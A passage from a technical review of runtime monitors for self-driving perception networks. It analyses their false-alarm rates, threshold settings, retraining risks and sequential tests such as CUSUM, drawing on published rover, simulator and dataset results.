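| MarMot, darken | 12% | 24% | 28% | 33% |
| SelfOracle, convolutional | 7% | 22% | 18% | 14% |
| Ensemble | 0% | 34% | 0% | 11% |
| MC Dropout | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

SelfOracle's convolutional version flagged physical disturbances slightly more often when they were harmless than when they were harmful. This may be partly because the rover usually left the track 5 to 7 seconds after a harmful disturbance began, which gave the monitor little time to react. The ensemble separated harmful from harmless filters best, but it took slightly more than a tenth of a second per image on the rover's computer, which is too slow for a camera running at 10 frames a second.

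Ayerdi and colleagues conclude that, with the right thresholds, MarMot is the best of these monitors at telling harmful disturbances from harmless ones. The evidence is strong for faulty networks, where the mirror check reached an AUROC of 1.00 on both circuits. For physical disturbances, it reached only 0.54 and 0.55, barely better than chance. The noise check reached 0.85 on Circuit 1 but 0.48 on Circuit 2, so a developer couldn't have known in advance which check to trust.

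Circuit 2 is also a small test of changed lane markings, because the thresholds came from Circuit 1, which has no broken lines or extra line. The mirror check raised no alarms in 30 normal laps on Circuit 1 and three in 35 on Circuit 2, while the ensemble raised two and then one. Differences this small could easily be chance, and the tracks also differ in shape.

### How far the rover results reach

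Each circuit has nine recordings, so alarms in four of them give a rate of 44%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 14% to 79%. A monitor that raised no alarms in the 32 minutes of normal driving could still have a true rate of up to 5.6 alarms an hour.

The rover drove on a white laboratory floor with no traffic, at a top speed of 0.4 metres per second (about 1.4 km/h). A public road has far more variety, which could raise the number of nuisance alarms. The researchers also chose disturbances close to the point where the rover would fail, so the results provide little evidence about milder changes, such as the slight shifts in lighting that set off alarms on Cheng's track.

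The definition of failure was also lenient. A lap counted as a failure only if the rover crossed the boundary with both front wheels and lost sight of the line, so a lap with one wheel outside counted as successful. Some of the "false" alarms may have been warnings of near misses.

### Raising the threshold

Ayerdi and colleagues suggest a 20% margin where false alarms are very costly, but they don't test it. Stocco, Weiss and colleagues had earlier tried a more systematic method for SelfOracle. They fitted a gamma distribution, a skewed bell curve for positive numbers, to the reconstruction errors from normal driving. If $F(x)$ is the share of this distribution below $x$ and $\epsilon$ is the acceptable false-alarm rate, the threshold is

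$$\theta = F^{-1}(1-\epsilon)$$

In the example, the average error is about 0.038. The threshold is about 0.056 for a 5% false-alarm rate and 0.065 for a 1% rate. If a harmless change in the light raised every error by a fifth, the 0.065 threshold would flag nearly 7% of frames.

SelfOracle was tested in a driving simulator with three driving networks on three tracks. An alarm in a window of about three seconds counted as false if no crash or road departure followed soon after.

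| Autoencoder | Setting | False alarms, normal driving | False alarms, changed weather or light | Failures predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational | 5% | 4.6% | 11.9% | 77% |
| Variational | 1% | 0.2% | 5.2% | 56% |
| Single-layer | 5% | 5.2% | 10.6% | 72% |
| Single-layer | 1% | 0.2% | 5.3% | 60% |
| Deep | 5% | 4.5% | 6.1% | 56% |
| Deep | 1% | 0.9% | 1.2% | 11% |

Under changed conditions, the variational autoencoder's false-alarm rate at the 1% setting rose from 0.2% to 5.2%, or from roughly 2 alarms an hour to as many as 60. Stocco, Weiss and colleagues call the increase in false alarms under these conditions moderate. At this stricter setting, the autoencoder also missed more than a quarter of the failures it had predicted at the looser one.

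*DeepGuard* (Hussain, Ali and Hong, 2021) had less success with a strict threshold. It used the same simulator and three types of driving network as SelfOracle, but at the 1% setting both detections and false alarms fell to almost zero. It therefore used 5%, at which its variational autoencoder predicted 80% to 94% of failures, with false-alarm rates of 10% to 15% in changed conditions. Some of SelfOracle's autoencoders also detected almost nothing at 1%, so whether a strict setting is usable depends on the monitor.

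DeepGuard also acts on its alarms. A slightly raised error leads at most to a lane-departure warning, a larger one slows the car, and the largest triggers emergency braking and returns control to the driver. A mild false alarm is therefore less disruptive, but a harmless change that raises the error far enough would still stop the car. Hussain and colleagues report that these measures prevented 87% to 89% of the predicted failures, but they don't report how often the car braked unnecessarily.

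Good results in a simulator may not carry over to a real camera. When Ayerdi and colleagues ran SelfOracle's variational autoencoder on simulator recordings, it predicted all 65 failures caused by weather or darkness. On the rover, the same type of autoencoder predicted about 10% of the failures caused by filters or physical disturbances.

### Retraining on recent normal driving

A developer can also leave the threshold alone and teach the monitor that the scenes behind its false alarms are normal. Stocco and Tonella (2021), in *Confidence‐driven weighted retraining for predicting safety‐critical failures in autonomous driving systems*, tried this with SelfOracle's variational autoencoder. They attribute many of its false alarms to scenes that are normal but rare in the training data. Their method has three steps:

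1. Record the frames that the monitor flags during ordinary driving.
2. Keep those on which the car seemed to drive well, judged either by low MC Dropout uncertainty or by the car's distance from the centre of the road.
3. Retrain the autoencoder, giving more weight to images that it rebuilt badly.

The method doesn't require anyone to label the images. With the best autoencoder, selecting frames with MC Dropout cut the average number of falsely flagged frames per run from 149 to 11, and selecting them by distance from the centre cut it to 3. If a run lasts three minutes, as in an example in the paper, selecting by distance reduces falsely flagged frames from about 3,000 an hour to about 60. The retrained monitor also predicted 91% of failures in rain, up from 73%.

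However, Stocco and Tonella measured the drop in false alarms on the same tracks and in the same sunny weather as the original training. Their result shows that retraining can remove alarms on rare but familiar scenes. It doesn't show that retraining removes nuisance alarms after a change in the light, and neither does the rain test, because the retraining data contained no rainy frames.

Retraining can make the monitor stop flagging a harmful change. Stocco and Tonella warn that this could happen if the driving network temporarily handles inputs that should count as anomalies. For example, a car may hold its lane perfectly in glare that hides pedestrians. The alarm would then count as false under both of their measures, and retraining would make the monitor treat glare as normal.

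Activation-based detectors have the same problem. In the earlier Mahalanobis example with ten features, a low sun moved a brightness feature by 0.5, and the feature's training spread was 0.1. If the developer adds low-sun drives to the training data and the spread grows to 0.3, the detector flags about 15% of the low-sun frames instead of 96%. But it also flags only about 38% of frames with dangerous glare that moves the same feature by 0.8, when it previously flagged almost all of them.

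Much therefore depends on how the developer decides that a drive went well. MC Dropout raised no alarm in any of the 122 recordings in which a filter or physical disturbance drove the rover off the track. Stocco and Tonella probably used a stricter threshold, so MC Dropout might have done better as a filter for retraining data. But a measure that stays low until the vehicle leaves the road could label the frames just before a failure as normal.

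Stocco and Tonella recommend keeping some older data so that the monitor doesn't forget earlier conditions, and retesting it after each update. Tests on old normal data can't show whether the monitor has begun to treat dangerous scenes as normal. To detect that, the developer has to check after every retraining that the monitor still flags a fixed set of recordings that end in failure, like those from the rover.

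## Detectors trained on perception errors in KITTI and BDD100K

To retrain a shift detector on drives that went well, a developer needs a way to identify those drives, and low uncertainty or a well-centred car is weak evidence. Labelled driving data allows a better check because the developer can compare the objects a perception network reported with the objects actually in the scene. A small classifier can then learn to predict from the network's activations whether the network has missed something. Low-sun frames in which the network found every car and pedestrian count as examples of "no error", so a classifier trained on them should learn to ignore the sun.

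### From activations to a predicted miss

Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub (2021) trained an early version in *Per Frame mAP Prediction for Continuous Performance Monitoring of Object Detection*. Their monitor predicts when an object detector's mean average precision (mAP) drops. mAP measures how well the detector finds each class of object, averaged over the classes.

*Run-time Introspection of 2D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems* (Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues, 2024) labels a frame an error if its mAP is below 0.5. Its monitor uses only the activations from the last layer of the backbone, the part of the detector that extracts features from the image. One version, LFR, passes these activations unchanged to a second network that predicts whether the frame is an error. Another, LF-ASH, first sets the weakest 70% to 90% of them to zero.

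Averaging over classes can hide a dangerous miss. Suppose a frame contains ten cars and two pedestrians, and the detector finds all the cars but only one pedestrian. The mAP is about 0.75, so the frame counts as error-free. Keser and Knoll (2026), in *LFA*, therefore count any missed object as an error. Their method has four steps:

1. Train the object detector on a driving dataset, then freeze it.
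2. Run it on labelled images that it hasn't seen, and match its boxes to the labelled objects of the same class. A match requires an overlap (IoU) of at least 0.5. If any labelled object has no match, the frame is an error.
3. Take the activations from all four stages of the backbone and average each channel over the image, which gives four vectors of 256 to 2,048 numbers.
4. Train a small network to weigh the four vectors against each other and predict "error" or "no error", then test it on further images.

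LFA differs from LFR and LF-ASH mainly in using all four stages instead of only the last. With Faster R-CNN, it gave the most weight to the second stage on KITTI and to the third on BDD100K, and almost none to the first on either dataset. Keser and Knoll suggest that deeper features cope better with BDD100K's varied weather and light. That would help reduce nuisance alarms, but they didn't test the monitor on harmless changes.

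The table compares LFA with LFR on both datasets, using Faster R-CNN and the newer detector DETR. "Missed errors" is the share of error frames that the monitor failed to flag. The last column is calculated from the published figures.

| Dataset and object detector | Monitor | AUROC | F1 | Missed errors | Precision, if F1 refers to errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, DETR | LFA | 0.912 | 0.876 | 21.0% | 98% |
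| | LFR | 0.891 | 0.952 | 6.0% | 96% |
| KITTI, Faster R-CNN | LFA | 0.842 | 0.700 | 19.9% | 62% |
| | LFR | 0.793 | 0.648 | 19.9% | 54% |
| BDD100K, DETR | LFA | 0.805 | 0.878 | 13.2% | 89% |
| | LFR | 0.774 | 0.775 | 33.3% | 93% |
| BDD100K, Faster R-CNN | LFA | 0.716 | 0.805 | 3.1% | 69% |
| | LFR | 0.697 | 0.802 | 4.2% | 69% |

LFA has the higher AUROC in all four cases, but on KITTI with DETR it missed over three times as many errors as LFR. Pruning didn't help in this comparison, since LF-ASH missed at least as many errors as LFR in every case. By contrast, Yatbaz and colleagues' earlier *Introspection of 2D Object Detection Using Processed Neural Activation Patterns* reports 14% fewer missed errors on BDD100K with such processing.

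### Recovering the false alarms

Keser and Knoll report no false-alarm rate and no precision, the share of alarms that are correct. But F1 combines precision $P$ with recall $R$, the share of errors caught, so one can solve for precision:

$$P = \frac{F_1 R}{2R - F_1}$$

For LFA with Faster R-CNN on BDD100K, an F1 of 0.805 and a recall of 0.969 give a precision of about 0.69, so roughly three alarms in ten would be false. This assumes that F1 refers to the error class, which the paper doesn't specify. Yatbaz and colleagues averaged F1 over both classes.

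Precision alone doesn't give a rate per hour, because the number of alarms also depends on how often errors occur. If a share $\pi$ of frames contains an error and the camera records $F$ frames a second, then

$$\text{falsely flagged frames per hour} = 3600\,F\,\pi R\,\frac{1-P}{P}$$

At 10 frames a second, this comes to about $15{,}800\pi$ falsely flagged frames an hour, or about 790 if 5% of frames contain errors and 7,900 if half do. Keser and Knoll don't report the share of frames with errors either.

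The AUROC helps to narrow it down. At every threshold looser than the chosen one, the monitor catches at least a share $R$ of the errors. The area under the curve is therefore at least $R(1-r)$, where $r$ is the share of error-free frames flagged, and so

$$r \ge 1 - \frac{\text{AUROC}}{R}$$

For LFA with Faster R-CNN on BDD100K, this gives a false-alarm rate of at least 26%, whatever F1 refers to. At that rate, LFA would flag more than 9,000 frames in an hour of error-free driving.

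The true false-alarm rate is probably much higher. If scores follow bell curves of equal width, the monitor flags about 86% of error-free frames. Combined with the precision, that rate implies errors in 66% of all test frames. The same calculation also gives 66% for each of the three other monitors in the comparison. All four ran on the same frames, so their estimates should match, and their agreement supports both the bell-curve assumption and the reading of F1.

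| Test, LFA monitor | Estimated share of frames with an error | Estimated share of error-free frames flagged | Falsely flagged frames per hour at 10 frames a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, DETR | 91% | 13% | 430 |
| KITTI, Faster R-CNN | 37% | 28% | 6,500 |
| BDD100K, DETR | 81% | 46% | 3,200 |
| BDD100K, Faster R-CNN | 66% | 86% | 10,400 |

A monitor that flagged every BDD100K frame would have a precision of 66% and an F1 of 0.80, so a precision of 69% is only three percentage points better than flagging everything. LFA, which flags about 93% of frames, scores almost the same as such a monitor.

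The first row is the least certain. Keser and Knoll attribute LFR's good F1 there to DETR's accuracy, which they say leaves fewer error frames and an unbalanced test set. But if no more than half the frames contained errors, LFR's F1 could not exceed 0.944, given its AUROC and recall, and the published value is 0.952. Either most of those frames contain an error or F1 is defined differently in that test.

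### Any missed object counts

An object detector doesn't have to be bad to make errors in 66% of frames. If a frame contains ten road users and the detector finds each with a probability of 90%, independently of the others, it has a 65% chance of missing at least one. Even a perfect monitor would then raise an alarm on about two thirds of such frames.

Many of those alarms would be useless to a driver. A frame counts as an error whether the object detector misses a pedestrian ten metres ahead or a parked car in the distance, so an alarm about the parked car counts as correct even though the vehicle could have driven on safely. If alarms counted as correct only when perception was too poor for driving, probably more than three in ten of LFA's alarms on BDD100K with Faster R-CNN would be false.

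The mAP rule is more tolerant, but it doesn't account for how dangerous an error is. Yatbaz and colleagues show a frame that counted as error-free although the detector had missed a cyclist the car might have hit. In *Integrity Monitoring of 3D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems* (2024), they criticise earlier monitors for weighting all errors equally and propose filtering errors by location.

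*TRIM*, the lidar monitor that follows activation statistics over successive frames, counts only misses within a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide in front of the car. With this filter, 15% of test frames contain an error on nuScenes, a collection of 20-second driving scenes. The paper also reports false-alarm rates, so they don't have to be reconstructed. At two labelled frames a second, an hour has 7,200 frames, about 6,100 of them error-free.

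| TRIM setting | Errors caught | Error-free frames flagged | Falsely flagged frames per hour | Share of flagged frames that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default threshold | 66% | 37% | 2,260 | 76% |
| Threshold for 95% of errors | 95% | 76% | 4,630 | 82% |

These rates come from real driving, though from short scenes, and are far too high to use for warning drivers. *TRIM* recommends using the monitor alongside other evidence rather than as a standalone alarm.

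An earlier lidar monitor seems much better. In *Run-time Monitoring of 3D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems* (2024), Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues counted any missed object as an error, including those behind the car. On nuScenes, with the same type of object detector as TRIM, their monitor caught 86% of error frames and flagged 13.5% of error-free ones. On KITTI, with a different detector, it caught 79% and flagged 29%.

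Part of the gap may come from the labelling rule, which counts a frame as an error if any object in it is missed. A crowded street has more objects to miss, so a monitor can predict these errors fairly well just by recognising crowds. *TRIM* suggests that error frames tend to contain more objects, which would explain why the detector's own confidence did worse than chance as a warning signal. A monitor that relied on this cue would raise false alarms in busy streets even when perception made no errors.

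### Alarms blamed on missing labels

Some alarms counted as false may be correct. If the object detector misses a van that the annotators also missed, the frame counts as error-free, so a justified alarm counts as false. Keser and Knoll attribute two of LFA's false alarms on KITTI to missing labels, for distant vehicles in one frame and a bicycle in the other.

Their examples don't quite support this explanation. In both frames, the object detector had found the unlabelled objects, so unless it had missed something else, adding the labels would leave the frames error-free and the alarms would still be false. Keser and Knoll don't count how often label gaps occur, so there is no basis for a lower estimate of the false-alarm rate.

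Missing labels can also affect training. Yatbaz and colleagues note that distant objects in KITTI are sometimes unlabeled, which may confuse a monitor because the activations may indicate an object that the labels omit. Checking a random sample of false alarms by hand would show how many were really correct.

### Detecting shift and detecting errors

Despite these problems, there is a good reason to train on errors. Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors in 54 tests, pairing 27 sets of OOD images with two types of classifier. The monitors ranked differently at detecting OOD images than at detecting the classifier's mistakes. For example, a range monitor called Outside-the-Box caught the largest share of mistakes by a clear margin but didn't stand out at detecting OOD images.

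They also simulated a perfect shift detector, which flagged every OOD image and no others. Even when the OOD images showed new kinds of object, it typically missed more than 7% of the classifier's mistakes, because the classifier also made mistakes on familiar images. With altered or attacked images, it missed more and also rejected many correct answers. The tests used small images rather than driving scenes, but the same reasoning applies to driving. It is also consistent with the result on Indian road images, where discarding the most unusual ones improved segmentation only slightly.

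In *TRIM*, a nearest-neighbour score, which measures the distance to error-free training frames, reached an AUROC of 0.617 on driving data. A classifier trained on errors reached 0.679 using the same single-frame activations. At thresholds that caught 95% of errors, the nearest-neighbour score flagged 87% of error-free frames and the classifier flagged 83%. Training on errors helped, but at these thresholds both monitors would raise alarms on most frames.

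The gap is much larger in Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*. Their monitor compares a YOLOv8 detector's activations with features from DINO and learns to predict whether YOLOv8 has missed a person. On everyday photographs from COCO, its AUROC was 0.93, while three shift scores reached 0.53 to 0.54. This result may not hold for video from a car.

### A new road, camera or weather

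A classifier trained on perception errors can learn to ignore a harmless change only if the training data contains it. When the activations are unlike those in the training data, its output may be arbitrary. Yatbaz and colleagues tested this by training monitors on KITTI and running them on BDD100K, and vice versa. The table gives the monitors' AUROCs with Faster R-CNN. "Pooled statistics" refers to the method of Rahman and colleagues, which keeps only the mean, maximum and standard deviation of each channel.

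| Monitor | BDD100K, trained on BDD100K | BDD100K, trained on KITTI | KITTI, trained on KITTI | KITTI, trained on BDD100K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled statistics | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| LFR | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.48 |
| LF-ASH | 0.77 | 0.43 | 0.83 | 0.64 |

Results with two other object detectors were similar. After the change of dataset, no monitor had an AUROC above 0.67, and several did worse than chance.

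LF-ASH, trained on KITTI, missed only 1% of the errors on BDD100K, but the bound above means it must have flagged at least 56% of the error-free frames, or about 20,000 frames in an hour of error-free driving at 10 frames a second. LFR missed 91% of the errors in the same test, so it would have given a driver little warning when perception failed.

As with other dataset swaps, the change of camera probably makes the drop larger than a carmaker with a fixed camera would see. It's also unclear whether the object detector changed with the dataset. If it did, the monitor was reading activations from a network it wasn't trained on, and part of the drop would come from the change of network rather than from different road conditions.

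Newer work has done little to show how well these detectors transfer between datasets. Keser and Knoll trained and tested on the same dataset each time. LFA averages each channel over the image, much like the pooled statistics that transferred best. It may therefore lose less performance on a new dataset than LFR did, but nobody seems to have checked. *TRIM* covers only nuScenes and leaves other datasets to future work.

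Zimmermann and colleagues tested their monitor on images that looked different, including cartoons, sketches and photographs taken in bad weather. Its average AUROC fell from 0.93 to 0.80, still above the shift scores' 0.52 to 0.69. They kept the threshold they had set for a 5% false-alarm rate on ordinary photographs. Rejecting the flagged images raised the share of people detected in the remaining images from 64% to 85% on ordinary photographs, but only from 66% to 71% in bad weather. They don't report how many harmless bad-weather photographs the monitor rejected, so the nuisance-alarm rate in bad weather can't be determined.

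One remedy is to train the monitor on more images with harmless changes. *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (2026) alters labelled images in ways that leave the labels valid, runs the unchanged object detector on them and records how its performance changes. A monitor then learns to estimate that performance from the detector's internal responses to a single image. This method could supply many examples of harmless visible changes, but the alterations would have to resemble real conditions. In the benchmark by Keser and colleagues, monitors' reactions to artificial rain and fog poorly predicted their reactions to real weather.

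## Temporal filters, sequential tests and alarms per minute

Most of the false-alarm rates so far count single frames. A vehicle can combine the scores of successive frames before raising an alarm, which removes many brief false alarms. Combining scores doesn't help with a harmless change that lasts, such as dusk, and can make a false alarm more likely. Few studies count alarm events instead of flagged frames. The clearest counts cover less than 14 minutes of recorded driving and come from a system that doesn't use activations.

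### Hysteresis

With a single threshold, a score that hovers near it can switch the alarm on and off several times a second. Hysteresis uses two thresholds instead. The alarm starts when the score rises above the upper one and stops only when the score falls below the lower one.

Suppose seven successive frames score 0.30, 0.62, 0.55, 0.61, 0.48, 0.63 and 0.35. A single threshold of 0.60 produces three one-frame alarms. If the alarm starts above 0.60 and stops below 0.40, the driver gets only one alarm, but it lasts five frames, compared with three frames in total under the single threshold.

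Hysteresis, which starts an alarm at one threshold and ends it at a lower one, cut the false flags of *LSRE*'s danger classifier from 8.29% to 0.98% of frames in half an hour of uneventful simulated driving. The lower threshold can't have caused this drop, because it only makes alarms longer. If the versions with and without hysteresis used the same score, the cause must be a stricter threshold for starting an alarm, and a single threshold at that level would also have flagged at most 0.98% of frames. A stricter threshold normally misses more real dangers. *LSRE* reports that the system flagged 99.8% of dangerous events at least once, but doesn't compare this figure with and without the filter.

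The remaining 18 seconds of false alarm could be one long alarm or many short ones, so the hourly rate could be anywhere from 2 to about 350.

The 0.98% also applies only to routine driving. The published accuracy and recall imply much higher false-alarm rates on clips with emergency vehicles, roadworks and school buses. In the main set of emergency-vehicle clips, 54.4% of frames were safe. The unfiltered classifier was right on 85.7% of all frames and 98.6% of the dangerous ones, so it flagged about 25% of the safe ones. Across the six sets of clips, this rate ranged from 6% to 33%. Some of these alarms probably came just before a hazard, when an early warning is useful. The others suggest that harmless roadworks could set off far more alarms than the routine half hour did.

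### CUSUM and the mean time to false alarm

CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", adds up the amounts by which successive scores exceed an allowance:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - \delta)$$

Here $x_t$ is the score of frame $t$ and $\delta$ is the allowance, which the developer sets slightly above the normal score. The detector raises an alarm when the sum $S_t$ exceeds a limit $\tau$. Without the zero in the formula, a long run of normal frames could make the sum negative and delay a later alarm.

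Suppose normal frames score 0.5, the allowance is 1 and the limit is 3. The table compares one very unusual frame with a small, lasting rise in the score.

| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score, one unusual frame | 0.5 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Sum | 0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Score, small lasting rise | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
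| Sum | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.8 | **3.2** |

The unusual frame scores six times the normal value but causes no alarm. At 10 frames a second, the small rise causes an alarm at the eighth frame, 0.8 seconds after the rise began. This alarm is valuable if the rise comes from a dirty lens or thickening fog.

*Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo and Su, 2025) defines the mean time to false alarm as the average time until a detector's first alarm when nothing has changed. The false-alarm rate is one divided by this time. At 10 frames a second, one false alarm an hour corresponds to a mean time of 36,000 frames.

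Raising the limit $\tau$ lengthens this time much faster than it delays real alarms. Guo and Su (2026), in *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*, adapt a proof of this for a related detector that scores data in blocks of $m$ steps:

$$\text{mean time to false alarm} \ge m\,e^{q\tau}$$

The constant $q$ depends on the data and the detector's settings. With blocks of 50, a guaranteed mean time to a false alarm of 36,000 steps requires $q\tau \approx 6.6$, and ten times that requires 8.9. Raising the limit by 35% therefore cuts the guaranteed upper bound on the false-alarm rate to a tenth and increases the upper bound on the detection delay by at most 35%. This is a very good trade if the data satisfy the proof's assumptions.

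### What the guarantees assume

Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, started from a statistical test with a proven limit on false alarms. Each new frame gets a p-value, the share of calibration frames that are at least as unusual. The test then multiplies together one factor per frame:

$$M = \prod_i \varepsilon\, p_i^{\,\varepsilon-1}$$

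Cai and Koutsoukos average this product over all values of $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1, but a single value shows how it works. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, an ordinary frame with a p-value of 0.5 multiplies $M$ by 0.71, and a rare one with a p-value of 0.01 multiplies it by 5. If the p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected value of $M$ stays at 1 however many frames arrive. This makes $M$ a martingale, and the probability that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1%.

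The p-values behave this way only if the new frames are exchangeable with the calibration frames, and successive video frames aren't. About one normal frame in 100 has a p-value of 0.01 or less. If the camera records ten nearly identical copies of that frame within a second, $M$ grows by a factor of $5^{10}$, or about ten million, although there was only one unusual view.

Cai and Koutsoukos acknowledge that the martingale keeps growing on time-correlated frames even when they are normal. They therefore apply it to a short sliding window and assume that its frames are exchangeable, differing mainly by random noise. In a second version, an autoencoder reconstructs each frame several times, and each reconstruction gives a p-value. The 2020 paper treats these p-values as independent and uniformly distributed. In *Real-time out-of-distribution detection in cyber-physical systems with learning-enabled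 components* (2022), Cai and Koutsoukos say that the p-values are neither, which removes the basis for the guarantee.

The 2022 paper also chooses the window so that the average autocorrelation of the scores is below 0.1. Neighbouring frames in such a window can still be strongly correlated, so this check doesn't restore the guarantee.

As a rule of thumb, CUSUM can still work well. In Cai and Koutsoukos's simulated braking test, the autoencoder version's values for normal and rainy frames overlapped by about 32%, too much for a threshold on single frames. With CUSUM added, the detector raised between zero and two false alarms in 108 normal episodes, depending on the settings. However, they had searched for settings with fewer than two false alarms, apparently on the same episodes, so the low count is partly due to the tuning. If all the episodes lasted about seven seconds, like the one they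 show, two false alarms would still mean roughly 10 an hour.

Luo, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction*, avoid the problem of similar frames by taking one image from each episode, such as a complete trip. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a small network on pairs of past images to pick the more recent one.
2. After each new episode, pair one of its images with a randomly chosen older image that the network hasn't seen, and let the network pick again.
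3. Multiply a running score by 1.46 if the answer is right and by 0.54 if it is wrong. Raise an alert when the score reaches 100.
4. Add the new image to the training data and update the network.

If nothing has changed, the network is right half the time, which is no better than chance. The running score is then a martingale, so the probability of ever raising a false alert is at most 1%, however long the deployment lasts. In 300 trials without any change, the method raised two false alerts.

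For a car, though, the guarantee applies to a sequence of drives, not to the frames within one drive. Luo and colleagues say that the method isn't meant to trigger a safety response during an episode. The score starts at 1 and takes 13 episodes to reach 100, even if every answer is right. The method suits a manufacturer that wants to know whether its fleet now drives in different conditions. It has no road results yet, since the tests used an aircraft simulator, a laboratory robot and standard datasets.

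### Dusk

A drive from afternoon into evening isn't exchangeable, because all the dark frames come at the end. Luo and colleagues tested this case with simulated aircraft taxiing along a runway. When they fed in the evening runs in chronological order, the alert came after about 14 runs on average, while the images still looked much like earlier ones. The alert was useful because darkness eventually made the aircraft run off the runway. In a car whose perception works well at night, the same alert would be a nuisance alarm, but it wouldn't violate the 1% guarantee, which covers only deployments in which nothing changes.

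Averaging has the same limitation. Suppose the scores of normal frames follow a bell curve and vary independently, and the developer always sets the threshold to flag 5% of normal averages. The table shows how often the detector would flag an average when one frame's score is raised by four standard deviations, and when dusk raises every frame's score by one.

| Frames averaged | Normal driving | One frame raised by 4 | All frames raised by 1 |
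|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 99% | 26% |
| 4 | 5% | 64% | 64% |
| 10 | 5% | 35% | 94% |
| 25 | 5% | 20% | over 99.9% |

Averaging the scores of 25 frames makes the detector much less sensitive to a single odd frame, but it raises the chance of an alarm at dusk from one in four to near certainty, because averaging cancels out random variation but not the effect of darkness. In real video, the scores of successive frames rise and fall together, so both effects of averaging would be weaker.

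Another difficulty with CUSUM is deciding what to do after an alarm. Developers usually reset the sum to zero. If dusk raises every score to 1.4, as in the earlier example, the detector then raises a new alarm every eight frames, or 4,500 an hour. Without a reset there is one long alarm, but the sum grows by 0.4 a frame and reaches 14,400 after an hour. When the scores return to 0.5, the sum falls by only 0.5 a frame, so the alarm stays on for another 48 minutes. Capping the sum prevents this delay, and with a cap of 6 the alarm ends after six normal frames.

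The cap shortens the alarm after dusk has passed but doesn't prevent it. A developer could prevent it by comparing each frame with the average of the last five minutes instead of the training data. If the light changes steadily over half an hour and raises the score by 1, the score never gets more than about 0.08 above this moving baseline, and CUSUM raises no alarm. But it also raises no alarm if fog thickens at the same rate until it hides pedestrians. Retraining on recent drives carries the same risk, but a moving baseline takes effect within minutes and without anyone checking how the drive went.

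Cai and Koutsoukos try a more selective remedy, weighting each pixel by its influence on the monitored network's output. Without the weighting, a speed-limit sign in one simulated drive raised the score of the autoencoder version until the car had passed, because the autoencoder couldn't reproduce the sign well. The weighting damped this effect but delayed alarms in gradually increasing rain by about four frames, or 0.2 seconds, which they consider reasonable because light rain hardly affected the network. The method should work best when a harmless change affects parts of the image that the network doesn't use, unlike dusk, which changes the whole image.

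### Twenty-second episodes from real roads

The same paper includes a test on real recordings from Ford, at 7 frames a second. The monitored network estimates how the car's heading changes. One version of the detector uses the autoencoder's pixel errors. The other is activation-based, because it measures the distance between a separate network's output vector for each image and a fixed centre. Neither version raised a false alarm in 50 normal episodes of 20 seconds each.

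Those episodes add up to less than 17 minutes, so the true rate could be as high as 11 an hour at 95% confidence. "Normal" here meant cloudy weather on freeways, overpasses and bridges, the conditions of the training drive. Cai and Koutsoukos describe only one such drive, and the normal episodes may come from it too. If so, the test shows that the detector raises no alarms on the drive it was trained on, which is much easier than raising none on a different cloudy day.

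The other 50 episodes came from a sunny drive through a residential area. Nearly every version of the detector raised an alarm in all 50, on average 1.4 to 2.3 seconds after the start, and the paper counts these alarms as correct. In the example shown, the network's heading errors were larger than on the freeway, but the paper doesn't report whether they were large enough to affect the driving. If they weren't, the alarms on this ordinary suburban drive were false.

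### CUSUM on forecasting errors

Guo and Su apply CUSUM to the distance between the paths a trajectory prediction network forecasts for nearby road users and the paths they actually take. This signal doesn't come from activations, but it shows how much a score can vary when nothing is wrong.

The forecasting errors fell into a low and a high group. Across two networks and three real traffic datasets, the high group made up 6% to 42% of the data. The lowest share came from highways, where traffic is easier to predict. A car that leaves the highway for a busy junction can therefore produce a long run of high but normal errors, and an ordinary CUSUM detector adds them up just as it would add up errors caused by a real change.

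Their 2025 detector first assigns the current error to a group, then updates that group's sum, which has its own limit. In simulated sequences where each group tended to persist, this raised the mean time to false alarm from about 1,200 steps to 2,240 and cut the detection delay from 18.7 steps to 11.2. False alarms would fall from 30 an hour to 16 at 10 steps a second, and from 6 an hour to about 3 at 2 steps a second. Each sequence was only 3,000 steps long, so these averages are rough.

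The paper also gives a false-alarm rate of about 0.035 in another test. By its definition, that would mean one false alarm about every 29 steps, which is hard to reconcile with a mean time of 2,240. The 0.035 may instead be a share of frames or sequences.

In the 2026 paper, Guo and Su replace the two sums with a model of how errors switch between the groups. Their guarantee assumes that the switching probabilities stay fixed as long as nothing unusual happens. This is a demanding assumption, because they measured a switching probability of 0.15 for cars following one another on a highway and 0.91 in an area full of pedestrians. If the developer fitted the model to highway driving, arriving in a town centre could count as a change. A model fitted to both would be less likely to raise that alarm, but also less sensitive to real changes in either place.

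The 2026 paper also compares some of the detectors at a very high false-alarm rate. It reports most delays at a mean time to false alarm of "≈ 2". If this is a base-10 logarithm, as in the earlier paper's results, it means one false alarm every 100 steps, or 360 an hour at 10 steps a second. The detectors' rankings at that rate may not hold at one false alarm an hour.

In both papers, the changes to detect were artificial alterations of recorded trajectories, chosen to increase the forecasting error. The tests included no harmless changes, for which the detector should not raise an alarm.

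### Counting triggers per minute

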